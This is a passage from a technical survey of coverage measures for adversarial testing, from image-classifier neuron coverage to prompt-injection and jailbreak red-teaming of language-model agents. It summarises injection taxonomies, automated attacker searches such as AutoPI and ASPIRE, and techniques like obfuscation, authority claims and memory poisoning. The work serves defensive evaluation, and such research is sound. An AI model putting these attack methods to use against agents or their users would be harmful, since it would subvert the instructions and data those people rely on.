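| Noon, with a sticker | 4 | 0 | 9 | 0 | −1 | Speed limit 80 |
| Glare from a low sun | 12 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 | Stop |

With a threshold of 0 and four sections per neuron, the coverage figures are as follows.

| Tests | Neuron coverage | Multi-section | Boundary | Strong activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon and dusk | 75% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Noon, dusk and sticker | 75% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
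| Noon, dusk and glare | 100% | 44% | 13% | 25% |

The sticker fools the classifier without raising any of the four figures, because each neuron's output had already occurred in some ordinary image and only the combination is new. The glare raises all four even though it is harmless.

### Pairs of neurons and unusual activity

In *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sun, Huang and colleagues considered neuron coverage too weak because a few training images can bring it to 100%. Their four measures, modelled on MC/DC, apply to pairs of neurons in adjacent layers, with the first neuron treated as the condition and the second as the decision.

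Sign-sign coverage is the closest to the original. Two inputs cover a pair if the first neuron switches on or off between them, no other neuron in its layer does, and the second neuron also switches. In value-sign coverage, no neuron in the first layer switches, but the first neuron's output changes by an amount the tester considers significant, and the second neuron switches. The remaining two, sign-value and value-value coverage, require a significant change in the second neuron's output instead of a switch.

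Value-sign coverage can register the sticker in the example. Between the plain noon image and the one with the sticker, *c* rises from 7 to 9, none of the four neurons switches on or off, and the neuron in the next layer switches off. But two harmless images of different signs could cover the same pair, so a covered pair does not indicate an attack.

These measures also require a lot of testing. Two adjacent layers of 1,000 neurons contain a million pairs, and for sign-sign coverage each pair needs two inputs that switch exactly one neuron in the first layer. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) reports that sign-sign coverage rises very slowly as a tool generates tests. The tool has a relaxed rule that lets several neurons switch at once.

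Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed in 2019, measures how far an input's pattern of neuron outputs lies from the patterns in the training data. One version is a ratio of distances:

surprise of *x* = (distance from *x* to *x*ₐ) / (distance from *x*ₐ to *x*ᵦ)

Here *x*ₐ is the training input nearest to *x* that has the label the model gives to *x*, and *x*ᵦ is the training input nearest to *x*ₐ that has a different label. If the distance from *x* to *x*ₐ is 6 and the distance from *x*ₐ to *x*ᵦ is 4, the surprise is 6/4 = 1.5. Another version estimates how likely the pattern would be if it came from the training data. To turn surprise into a coverage measure, testers choose an upper limit, divide the range below it into intervals, and count the intervals that the tests reach.

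### The case for measuring inside the network

The main attraction is that none of these measures requires anybody to think of an attack. They also give a test generator something to aim for. Pei and colleagues took several networks trained for the same task and searched for inputs on which they disagreed, so that nobody had to label the images by hand. Starting from an image that every network put in class *c*, their tool followed the gradient of

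(sum of the other networks' scores for *c*) − λ₁ × (one chosen network's score for *c*) + λ₂ × (output of one inactive neuron)

The first two terms make the chosen network's output differ from the others', and the last activates a neuron that no earlier test has reached. On 15 networks, the tool found thousands of errors, averaging about one per second on a laptop. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on the original image but turned right into a guardrail when the image was slightly darker. The generated inputs covered 33.2% more neurons than the same number of adversarial images. *RobOT* (2021) describes later tools, such as DeepHunter and ADAPT, that use the measures from *DeepGauge* in a similar way.

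Ma and colleagues offered evidence more relevant to attacks. They measured coverage on 5,000 ordinary photographs, then added an equal number of adversarial versions. On ResNet-50, a network with about 94,000 neurons, boundary coverage rose from 4.1% to 11.5% when they made those versions with a repeated gradient attack similar to PGD. They concluded that higher coverage could mean a better chance of finding defects.

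Their results give reasons for caution. On another network, VGG-19, a one-step gradient attack raised boundary coverage from 2.8% to 8.7%, but the Carlini-Wagner attack, which they called arguably the most effective of the four they used, raised it only to 2.9%. Plain neuron coverage hardly changed under any attack. The comparison also doubled the number of images, and adding images of any kind can raise these measures but never lower them. A fair test would have added the same number of altered but harmless images.

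### Coverage and robustness

In the 2019 criticism that Cody and colleagues tried to rebut, Li and colleagues argued that adversarial inputs are spread throughout the space that these measures divide up. If so, a test can reach a section without finding the adversarial inputs in it, much as the noon and dusk images did in the example.

Dong, Liu and colleagues tested the connection on 100 models in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They trained 25 classifiers on either MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), attacked each in three ways, and retrained it separately on each resulting set of adversarial images. One of their robustness measures was the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest change to an image that can alter its label.

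Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with this score, between −0.16 and −0.29 on a scale from −1 to +1. The only positive correlation between coverage and robustness, for strong neuron activation coverage on CIFAR-10, was also weak. These results count against coverage less than they seem to, because Dong and colleagues ran the same ordinary test images through different models, whereas coverage is supposed to show which set of tests is better for one model.

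Dong and colleagues' retraining experiment is a more direct challenge. If adversarial images that raise coverage are especially valuable, models retrained on them should gain more robustness. They found no such relationship for any of the measures, and the correlation was negative for top-*k* neuron coverage on CIFAR-10. They warned that results varied between families of networks, with GoogLeNet models often showing the opposite pattern to the others.

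*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared 200 test sets of 1,000 images each on one VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, using the Carlini-Wagner attack. The correlation between sign-sign coverage and the share of adversarial images in a set was −0.54. Sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage, so choosing the set with the highest coverage would usually have meant getting fewer adversarial images. This was a small check on a single network.

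According to *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026), Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) showed that generating tests to raise neuron coverage can produce less natural inputs, and that coverage can even correlate negatively with finding faults. Adversarial tests can use unnatural inputs, but these are of little use if no attacker in the threat model could produce them.

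### Layer-wise coverage and its critics

In 2023, Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed a measure called neural coverage, or NLC, to remedy the faults of its predecessors. It has no threshold and takes account of how neurons vary together. For each layer of *m* neurons, it uses the covariance of every pair, which is large and positive if the two outputs tend to rise and fall together, and large and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls:

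NLC of a layer = (1/*m*²) × (sum of |covariance of neurons *i* and *j*| over all *i* and *j*)

The NLC of the network is the sum over its layers. In Yuan, Pang and Wang's experiments, it outperformed the earlier measures.

In a critical review published in January 2026, Kim and colleagues argued that NLC is not a coverage measure, since adding tests can lower it. (Two of them, Kim and Yoo, had helped invent surprise adequacy, a rival measure.) If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

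Yuan, Pang and Wang had anticipated this problem and proposed ignoring any test that lowers the total. But then the result depends on the order of the tests. If the +10 and −10 come first, the other two tests are ignored and the total stays at 100. If the +5 and −5 come first, the total starts at 25 and rises to 62.5, because all four tests count. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest total was up to 10.42% below the highest.

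They also pointed out that NLC has no maximum, so testers can't express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop. In every network they examined, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, which undermines the claim that NLC measures each layer. They suggested replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which better reflects how the outputs are spread, but acknowledged that this would not solve the problems of order and falling totals.

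Kim and colleagues' most important objection concerns how researchers judge such measures. Yuan, Pang and Wang assumed that a good measure must score a set of adversarial images higher than the ordinary test set. Kim and colleagues replied that coverage is different from the ability to reveal faults. In ordinary software, one test that crashes the program covers less code than a full set of passing tests. Similarly, a set made up entirely of adversarial images could reveal many errors while leaving most of the network's normal behaviour untested.

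Yuan, Pang and Wang had also assumed that images with small adversarial changes that leave the label unchanged make weak tests. Kim and colleagues checked this with 101 mutants, which are versions of a network with deliberately planted faults. The altered images exposed 46 of the mutants, and the ordinary images exposed 44. This difference is too small to show that altered images are better, but it counts against the assumption that they must be worse. Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage measures by a wider range of faults, including mistakes that developers make in code and training settings.

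Their argument is persuasive for functional testing, which checks that a component does its ordinary job. It also greatly weakens the case for using these measures in security testing. If a good functional measure doesn't have to rise when attacks succeed, a high score is not evidence that the component can withstand attacks.

### Neuron coverage in language models

*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested five existing measures on four language models. The researchers started with 1,500 ordinary requests and added either 500 paraphrases of requests already in the set, 500 plainly harmful requests, or 500 jailbreak prompts. A useful measure should barely change with the paraphrases and rise sharply with the jailbreaks. The table shows the relative increase in neuron coverage in the attention layers, which combine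 information from different parts of the text.

| Model | Safety training | Paraphrases | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | No | 1.9% | 3.6% | 7.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Yes | 3.2% | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Pythia-12B | No | 4.8% | 7.5% | 24.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | Yes | 2.7% | 3.4% | 10.1% |

On average, jailbreaks raised coverage by 15.23% and paraphrases by 3.16%. In the other main type of layer, the jailbreak figure was only 2.96%.

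The largest increase was in Pythia, which has no safety training for a jailbreak to defeat, so the measure must be responding to something other than a broken defence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmful topics activate different neurons, and that jailbreaks often use unusual templates and instructions. To separate these explanations, they would have needed to test harmless requests written in the same templates.

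Ren and colleagues used this kind of control for a different attack, in which small changes to a text make a model misclassify it. For example, changing "medicine" to "medicwne" altered the model's answer, while changing "How" to "Htow" did not. They took 5,000 correctly classified texts and added either 5,000 adversarial versions or 5,000 versions with similar but harmless changes. Across 33 combinations of measure, setting and type of model, the adversarial texts raised coverage by an average of only 0.28 percentage points more than the harmless ones.

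In models such as BERT, harmless changes raised boundary coverage by 19.3 points and adversarial changes raised it by 19.8. In models such as T5, harmless changes raised it slightly more, by 20.8 points against 19.9. Some of the differences in favour of adversarial texts were statistically significant, but they were too small to help a tester much. Ma and colleagues' image experiments didn't include harmless changes as a control, so their increases may also have come largely from the extra altered images.

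The measures worked better as inputs to other tools. Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise jailbreaks from the number of active neurons in each part of the model, and it was right 93.61% of the time on average. On Pythia, however, it wrongly flagged about 18% of the harmless questions in one data set and missed 23% of the jailbreaks made by one gradient-based method. They did not test it against an attacker who was trying to keep the neuron counts normal, and many other defences have failed this kind of adaptive test.

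They also used coverage to guide the search for new jailbreaks against Llama 2. In each round, GPT-4 rewrote the current prompts, and the tool kept the versions that raised coverage most. By the fifth round, there were 32 successful jailbreaks, compared with 12 when the tool chose versions at random. But the guided search already led 6 to 2 in the first round, before coverage had influenced the choice of prompts, so luck may explain part of the gap.

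### Using the measures in an adversarial test plan

Internal measures are more dependable for comparing sets of inputs. Ren and colleagues found that in 26 of 33 cases coverage reflected how varied the inputs were, and in 30 of 33 it reflected how evenly they were spread across categories. The traffic-sign team could use such a measure to check whether its simulated dusk images exercise the network as widely as real dusk photographs.

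The team could also look at the images that produce the most unusual activity. If one shows a reflection that nobody had considered, and an attacker could create it with a lamp, the team has found an attack to add to its list. The measure draws attention to the image, but people still have to work out the cause and decide whether it fits the threat model.

The team should not add a percentage of activated neurons to attempt coverage or use it as a substitute. Suppose the tests activate 92% of the classifier's neurons. The team can't tell which sticker, lamp or poster would activate the other 8%, or whether any attack would. With attempt coverage, the team can see that an item such as "sticker, dusk" is untested and test it next.

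## Coverage for language models and agents

Listing untested items is harder when the component reads text. An agent, which is a language model connected to software tools, might take a user's request, search an inbox, open a web page and send an email. An attacker could have written anything it reads along the way.

### What changes when the input is text

Testers can limit the norm of a change to an image, but text has no natural distance of this kind. Deleting the word "not" changes one word and reverses the meaning of a sentence, while translating the sentence into French changes every word and keeps the meaning. An attacker who writes a malicious web page also doesn't need to start from an original text.

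Random sampling won't work either. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) estimate in *SoK*, a survey of prompt-injection attacks, that there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens (words or word fragments). Even people struggle to write attacks that work. In two public competitions, only about 2% of the distinct submissions succeeded.

The right response to a sentence also depends on its context. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that contains an instruction to send a finished report to a certain address. The agent should treat the instruction as part of the content if the user asked for a summary, but should send the report if the user asked it to do what the document says. The sender also matters, since a request for confidential details may be routine from a colleague but an attack from a stranger. A coverage item for an agent therefore has to include the user's request,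 the source of the text and what the agent can do, as well as the text itself.

An attacker can spread an attack over several messages, which multiplies the possibilities. With 34 techniques to choose from at each turn, a three-turn conversation has 34³ = 39,304 possible sequences of techniques. Damianakis and Psounis deal with this by labelling each turn separately, so their labels may not distinguish ten messages of gradual persuasion from a single message that uses the same technique.

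Some agents keep instruction files, a long-term memory and reusable skills, and reload them for later tasks. An attacker who gets a malicious note into one of these files can affect every later session. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the planting of the note and its later effect separately in such agents, which helps a developer see where an agent fails. But an agent that fails both tests might still resist the complete attack, because the testers' note may differ from any note the agent would write for itself.

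### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections. In a jailbreak, an attacker tries to make a model produce something that its safety training taught it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker's text overrides the instructions of the application or its user. The injection is direct if the attacker types it as the user, and indirect if it arrives in an email, a web page or the output of a tool.

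Many attacks are both injections and jailbreaks, but an attack can be only one of them. Getting a shop's chatbot to recommend a competitor is only an injection, because the model's safety training doesn't forbid the recommendation. If someone uses a fictional story to get dangerous information from a model with no application around it, the attack is only a jailbreak, because there are no instructions to override.

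Confusing jailbreaks with injections can distort a coverage figure. Damianakis and Psounis found that 20 of the 24 attack templates in one data set, Agent-SafetyBench, were jailbreaks, and the other four belonged to a single class of injection. The data set had appeared to contain all six of their injection classes.

### Nine dimensions of an injection

In November 2026, Chang and colleagues at Microsoft and two universities published a taxonomy that describes each injection along nine binary dimensions. They included a dimension only if no other dimension fully expressed it and changing it affected which defences could work.

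| Dimension | Basic category | More demanding category | What the more demanding category can get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Untrusted | Trusted | Limits on what untrusted text may trigger |
| Fragmentation | One text | Several texts that combine | Filters that check each text separately |
| Visibility | Visible to the user | Hidden | A person looking at the page |
| Readability | Readable as it stands | Needs decoding or translation | Filters that know fewer languages and codes than the model |
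| Condition | Acts at once | Waits for a condition | Trial runs that don't meet the condition |
| Lasting change | None | Alters the agent's memory or settings | Removal of the original text |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related to it | Restriction to actions that the task needs |
| Effect | Changes the agent's actions | Changes only the content | Checks on which tools the agent used |
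| User's task | Disrupted | Completed as well | Checks that the agent finished its task |

These choices give 2⁹ = 512 configurations, and the team wrote an example of each by hand for an imaginary email assistant. The nine dimensions form 36 pairs with four combinations each, or 144 pairs of categories.

The team then labelled nine existing benchmarks and found that 19 of the 144 pairs (13%) appeared in none of them. Pairs in which both categories were demanding were missing more often (15 of 36, or 42%) than the other pairs (4 of 108, or 4%). For example, one benchmark may contain hidden attacks and another may contain attacks on memory, without either containing a hidden attack on memory.

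Pair coverage is an easy standard to meet here, since six well-chosen attacks are enough to cover all 144 pairs. The nine benchmarks together still fell short, even though one of them contains 208,095 distinct attacks. Those attacks all belong to four scenarios, and the team labelled the scenarios rather than the individual attacks. A developer who relies on one benchmark will miss much more than the 13% missed by all nine together.

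To see whether the gaps matter, Chang and colleagues generated new tests for AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. Each scenario combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. They paired each of the office suite's 40 user tasks with a random attack, then had a language model rewrite the case so that the attack was conditional, related to the task and aimed only at content. An automatic labeller accepted 35 of the 40 rewritten cases on the first attempt and the rest within three attempts.

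None of the original 40 attacks worked against GPT-5.6-Luna, with or without a defence. Seven of the rewritten attacks worked without a defence. Among the defences, eight worked against MELON, three each against PromptArmor and a small filter based on the DeBERTa model, and one against CaMeL. The agent still completed 90% of the users' tasks with PromptArmor, 40% with the DeBERTa filter and 27.5% with CaMeL.

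The experiment shows that a score of zero on the original cases hid a real weakness. It doesn't show which property exposed the weakness, because the generator changed three properties at once and could also rewrite the user's request. The team had no control cases with new wording and the original properties, so the new wording may explain some of the successes. The difference between seven and eight successes is too small to suggest that MELON makes an agent less safe.

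### Six ways to build an injection

PIAtlas, the taxonomy in Damianakis and Psounis's survey, classifies an injection by the part of the text that the attacker shapes to make the model comply, regardless of what the attacker wants or how the text arrives. Its six classes divide into 34 techniques, and those into 131 sub-techniques. The table shows the share of attack templates that use each class in 13 benchmarks and in a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant and could adjust their attacks as they went.

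| Class | What the attacker shapes | Techniques | Benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 7 | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | 5 | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read it | 8 | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 7 | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role | 4 | 14% | 4% |
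| Output coercion | The form of the reply | 3 | 8% | 12% |

Disguised text was far more common in attacks on a live defence than it is in the benchmarks. Counting only classes that appear in at least 5% of the templates, AgentDojo contains four of the six classes and InjecAgent, another common benchmark, contains two. A defence that scores well on InjecAgent has therefore been tested against only those two. The competition column shows what attackers tried, and most of those attempts failed. The higher share of obfuscation there is a good reason to test it more often, but doesn't prove that it works better.

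### AutoPI's search and its rivals

AutoPI, which Damianakis and Psounis published in November 2026, uses PIAtlas as a search plan. For each scenario, it first tries the benchmark's own attack. If that fails, a language model writes one injection for each of 132 sub-techniques (the published 131 and one that the researchers added). If none succeeds, AutoPI reworks each injection up to three times, using a judge's diagnosis of why the attempt failed. The search stops at the first success or after 529 attempts (1 + 132 + 3 × 132).

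The researchers also ran a version that skips exploration and only reworks the benchmark's own attack. They compared both versions with three other systems. PIMiner builds a library of strategies in advance, CtH trains its attacker by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust models, and AutoDojo uses a language model to refine attacks on each target. The table gives results on AgentDojo. "Techniques" is success coverage, out of PIAtlas's 34 techniques.

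| Attacker | Qwen3.6-35B: scenarios broken | Qwen3.6-35B: techniques | Claude Haiku 5.5: scenarios broken | Claude Haiku 5.5: techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own attack | 10.4% | 5 | 4 of 97 | 5 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 5 of 97 | 4 |
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 | 5 of 97 | 7 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% (easier suites only) | 21 | 4 of 57 | 1 |
| AutoPI, full search | 42.9% | 31 | 6 of 97 | 9 |
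| AutoPI, reworking only | 68.2% | 20 | 6 of 97 | 5 |

For Qwen, the success rates compare the attackers at roughly equal compute, including training, except that AutoDojo used about three times its share. PIMiner got 32 attempts per scenario, CtH 41 and AutoPI's full search 529, because each AutoPI attempt uses much less compute. The technique counts come from longer runs in which the rival attackers had more than an equal share of compute.

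On Qwen, AutoPI's full search succeeded with ten more techniques than CtH, but part of that lead depends on how many successes are counted. When 98 successes were counted for each attacker, AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and CtH 16.5.

On a smaller benchmark, IPI Arena, the order was reversed. At an equal sample size, PIMiner's successful injections together used 16.9 techniques and AutoPI's used 8.8. PIMiner uses about five techniques in each injection, while AutoPI uses fewer than two. Every technique in a successful injection counts, even if it made no difference, so attackers that combine techniques have an advantage when successes are few.

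The results for Haiku need even more care. AutoPI broke one or two more scenarios than its rivals, and only two more than the benchmark's unmodified attack. It reached nine of 34 techniques on Haiku, which could mean that Haiku is robust or that the attackers were weak. The same search reached 31 techniques on Qwen, so it could use them, and no rival did much better on Haiku. Both facts suggest that Haiku is robust. But Qwen3.6-35B also wrote all of AutoPI's injections, and a stronger model might have found more.

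A very weak model can also have low success coverage, because the search stops at the first success. If the benchmark's own attack succeeded against a model in every scenario, AutoPI would never try anything else and would record five successful techniques, fewer than it found against Haiku. Success coverage therefore can't be interpreted without the success rate. AutoPI can also continue the search after a success, which is better for a developer who wants to know which techniques still work.

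### When success rate and coverage disagree

*ASPIRE*, a system developed mainly at Google, is the clearest example of the two measures diverging. It divides the search between one language-model "expert" that looks for new weaknesses and another that repairs near misses and extends successful attacks. It counts a vulnerability as distinct if the combination of harmful consequence, injection method and place where the injected text appears is new.

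| Search | Tests that succeeded | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploiting known weaknesses alone has a higher success rate than exploring alone, but it finds less than a third as many vulnerabilities, because repeated attacks on a known weakness tend to succeed but rarely reveal new ones.

The choice of measure can also change which defence looks best. On AgentDojo, PIGuard reduced ASPIRE's success rate the most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON reduced it only to 51.0%. But MELON cut the number of distinct vulnerabilities from 96 to 78, while PIGuard cut it only to 84. All six injection methods still worked against each defence.

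ASPIRE's success rates are not comparable with AutoPI's. ASPIRE chooses the harmful consequence and writes both the user's request and the injection, so it can concentrate on promising cases, while AutoPI has to attack the scenarios it is given. ASPIRE's coverage is also uneven. Its successful attacks used 60 of the 61 tools that an agent uses to read outside text, but only 52 of the 90 that it uses to change something, such as a payment or a file. The other 38 may be safe, or attacking them may need a longer chain of steps than the search managed.

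### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Reinforcement learning usually rewards an attacker for success and nothing else. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used a common version of this training. For each harmful request, the attacker model writes 16 attacks, each of which earns a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. Training then makes each attack more or less likely according to its advantage:

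advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose four of the 16 attacks work, three by telling a fictional story and one by claiming authority. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training reinforces the fictional story three times and the claim of authority once. The next batch will probably contain more stories, which produce more successes and more reinforcement. A technique that failed becomes less likely, even if a better version of it would have worked. A successful attack earns the same reward whether it uses a new technique or repeats an old one.

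Tava measured the effect by converting each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculating the average distance between attacks on the same request. If *d*ᵦ(*u*) is that average for request *b* after *u* rounds of attacker training, then

diversity retention = (sum of *d*ᵦ(*u*) over all requests) / (sum of *d*ᵦ(0) over all requests)

A value of 1 means the attacks are as varied as before training. In three runs, the value fell to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 after 24 rounds. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded at its first attempt rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Fictional and hypothetical stories accounted for none of the 20 successes before training and 63% of the 5,616 successes in the last three rounds.

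Some of the fall occurred because the attacks got longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the values were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, and used only two small models. In two of the runs, diversity first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level, so a check after one or two rounds would have missed the fall.

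Embeddings have a further weakness, which is that rewording a trick can make it look like a new one. Labels from a taxonomy avoid this. In Damianakis and Psounis's comparison, over 99% of CtH's successes against Qwen included a claim of authority, and PIMiner's favourite technique appeared in 93% of its successes. They also calculated the Jaccard distance between the techniques used in two successful attacks:

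distance = 1 − (techniques in both attacks) / (techniques in either attack)

Attacks with techniques {*a*, *b*} and {*b*, *c*} share one technique out of three, so their distance is 0.67. The average distance was 0.75 for AutoPI's full search, 0.60 for PIMiner, 0.45 for AutoDojo and 0.33 for CtH. AutoPI's average is higher partly because its injections carry fewer technique labels, and short lists overlap less.

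Repetition matters most when developers use the attacks to train a defence. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which the attacks added for training clustered around two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Li and colleagues found that a language model generating attacks without guidance mostly repeats a few familiar kinds. Their system therefore counts the tests it has collected for each combination of 9 risks, 12 strategies, 2 stages and 5 types of stored file, and prompts the generator to favour combinations with few tests. Their final benchmark has 330 cases, so it can cover at most 31% of the 1,080 combinations.

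*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead requires successful attacks in a minimum share of six threat categories. This prevents the search from settling on one category, but the requirement could be impossible to meet if a model is secure in several of them. Testers would then be under pressure to count doubtful cases as successes. Setting the minimum for attempted attacks rather than successful ones avoids this problem.

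### Union coverage

A single attack method usually has settings, and researchers tend to report the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose reporting union coverage, the share of test requests that at least one variant of the attack breaks:

union coverage = |*S*(*v*₁) ∪ *S*(*v*₂) ∪ … ∪ *S*(*v*ₙ)| / |*P*|

Here *P* is the set of requests and *S*(*v*) is the set of requests that variant *v* breaks. Union coverage is the success rate of an attacker who tries every variant. Despite its name, it doesn't measure how many attack classes the testers tried. It is the relevant figure in the earlier traffic-sign example, where an attacker could choose a different method for each sign.

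Maple and colleagues tried two jailbreaking methods on 100 harmful requests. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a request repeatedly, following one of three templates. In bijection learning, the attacker teaches the target model a code and then makes the request in that code. The team tested it with 36 combinations of settings.

| Method and target | Best single variant | Union coverage |
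|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 43% |

An attack's best variant can also succeed much more often than a typical one. Bijection learning's success rate against Mistral averaged 16% across all 36 variants, about a fifth of the best variant's rate.

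The figures don't fully separate the effect of using different templates from the effect of making more attempts. Repeating the best template three times might also have succeeded on more than 69% of the requests, but Maple and colleagues didn't test this. Their targets were small open models, so the gap may differ for the strongest systems. Union coverage cannot fall as testers add variants, so they need to report it with the list of variants and the number of attempts for each.

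### Does the taxonomy decide the score?

Damianakis and Psounis wrote the PIAtlas taxonomy, built AutoPI, an attacker that searches it, and used the same taxonomy to score AutoPI and its rivals. To avoid favouring AutoPI, they had a language model label each successful text in three separate calls, with the attacker's identity withheld, and normally counted a label only if two calls agreed. They also compared the attackers using embeddings, which don't depend on PIAtlas. By that measure, AutoPI led in variety on scenarios that the benchmark's own attack had failed to break, but over all scenarios PIMiner matched it on one embedding model and beat it on another. AutoPI's lead in variety is therefore partly a result of how PIAtlas defines variety, and nobody has yet run AutoPI with a different taxonomy.

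Merging two categories can raise a score, as with dusk and night in the traffic-sign model. Damianakis and Psounis call their six classes a heuristic and say that merging social engineering with scenario framing would still make sense. That would raise AutoDojo's class coverage against Qwen from 5 out of 6 to 5 out of 5.

The same tests can also have very different coverage under two taxonomies. The nine dimensions of Chang and colleagues don't include how an attacker persuades the model. Six attacks could therefore cover all 144 of their pairs using only plain instructions, some of them encoded, and include just two of PIAtlas's six classes. AutoPI writes each attack as a single line, and the benchmark sets the attack's goal and placement. It could cover every technique in PIAtlas without testing an attack split across several texts.

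Some evidence suggests that PIAtlas is reasonably complete within its own scope. Damianakis and Psounis compared its six classes with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes. They matched 779 categories to at least one class, judged that the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal, and found none that needed a seventh class. But they made these judgements themselves, and could easily have mistaken a category that needed a new class for one that described something else. Chang and colleagues say their own list is also open-ended, and suggest adding whether an attack arrives as text, image or sound and whether it spreads between agents.

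A team can reduce the influence of any one taxonomy by choosing its categories from the threat model before testing and drawing on more than one source. Adding the main PIAtlas class as a tenth factor to the nine dimensions gives 144 + 9 × 2 × 6 = 252 pairs, before the team removes any impossible ones. If an assistant only summarises documents and keeps no memory, an attack cannot make a lasting change to it, which rules out 22 pairs and leaves 230. The team restores all 22 if a later version of the assistant stores information about its users.

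## What can be concluded when no attack succeeds

However testers choose their categories, every attack they try will fail on some items. Suppose this happens for the item "sticker, dusk" after a search that meets the standard described earlier. The testers can then estimate an upper limit on how often such attacks succeed, but the estimate holds only if later attacks resemble the ones they tried. A certificate is stronger because it rules out every attack inside a stated region, although the region is usually small. Neither kind of evidence does much to rule out backdoor triggers, so testers also have to ask where the data and the model came from.

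### Failed attempts and the rule of three

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, if 3,000 attack attempts in a row fail, the probability *p* that an attempt succeeds is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If *p* were higher, the testers would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

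A rate of 0.1% sounds low, but an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in *m* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

If each attempt has a probability *p* of 0.1% of succeeding, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has a 99.995% chance of succeeding at least once. The true value of *p* could also be zero, and the testers cannot tell which is the case from 3,000 failures. To show that the attacker's chance is below 1%, they would need to lower the upper limit on *p* to one in a million. That takes about three million failures in a row, or 300 for every attempt the attacker can make.

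The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 attempts were 30 stickers on each of 100 photographs, and the photograph mostly determines whether a sticker works. The testers then have closer to 100 independent attempts, and the limit rises to about 3%.

When testers use an optimised search, one trial is one complete search. If PGD with all its restarts fails on each of 200 photographs, the limit is about 1.5%, but it applies only to that search with that budget. Testing more photographs does not make up for a weak search. In the earlier example, running PGD on another thousand photographs without dealing with the rounded pixel values would only have given the testers a more precise estimate of the wrong figure.

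### Reliability in expected use

Engineers who assess ordinary software often estimate how likely it is to fail in normal use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, adapt this approach to classifiers. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, each small enough that all its inputs should have the same correct label, and calculate

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

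Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong, and λ is the overall probability of a wrong label. The worked example uses points in a square as inputs and divides the square into 62,500 cells. It estimates each Opᵢ from existing data and each λᵢ by random sampling, then combines the uncertainties in these estimates into an upper limit on λ.

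The method assumes that successive inputs are independent and that the data set is a random sample of the inputs the classifier will receive in use. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption may not hold even without an attacker, because developers often balance their training data across categories.

An attacker breaks both assumptions. Suppose one image in 100,000 shows a certain pattern of stickers, and the classifier gets 80% of those images wrong but only 0.01% of the others. In normal use the failure rate is 0.011%, almost all of it from images without the pattern. If an attacker puts the pattern on a sign, the failure rate for that sign is 80%. The relevant failure rate is therefore the largest λᵢ among the cells the attacker can reach, however rare they are in normal use. Even that rate may be too low, because the attacker can also pick the worst inputs within the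 cell. The failures will not be independent either, since an attacker who finds a pattern that works will use it again.

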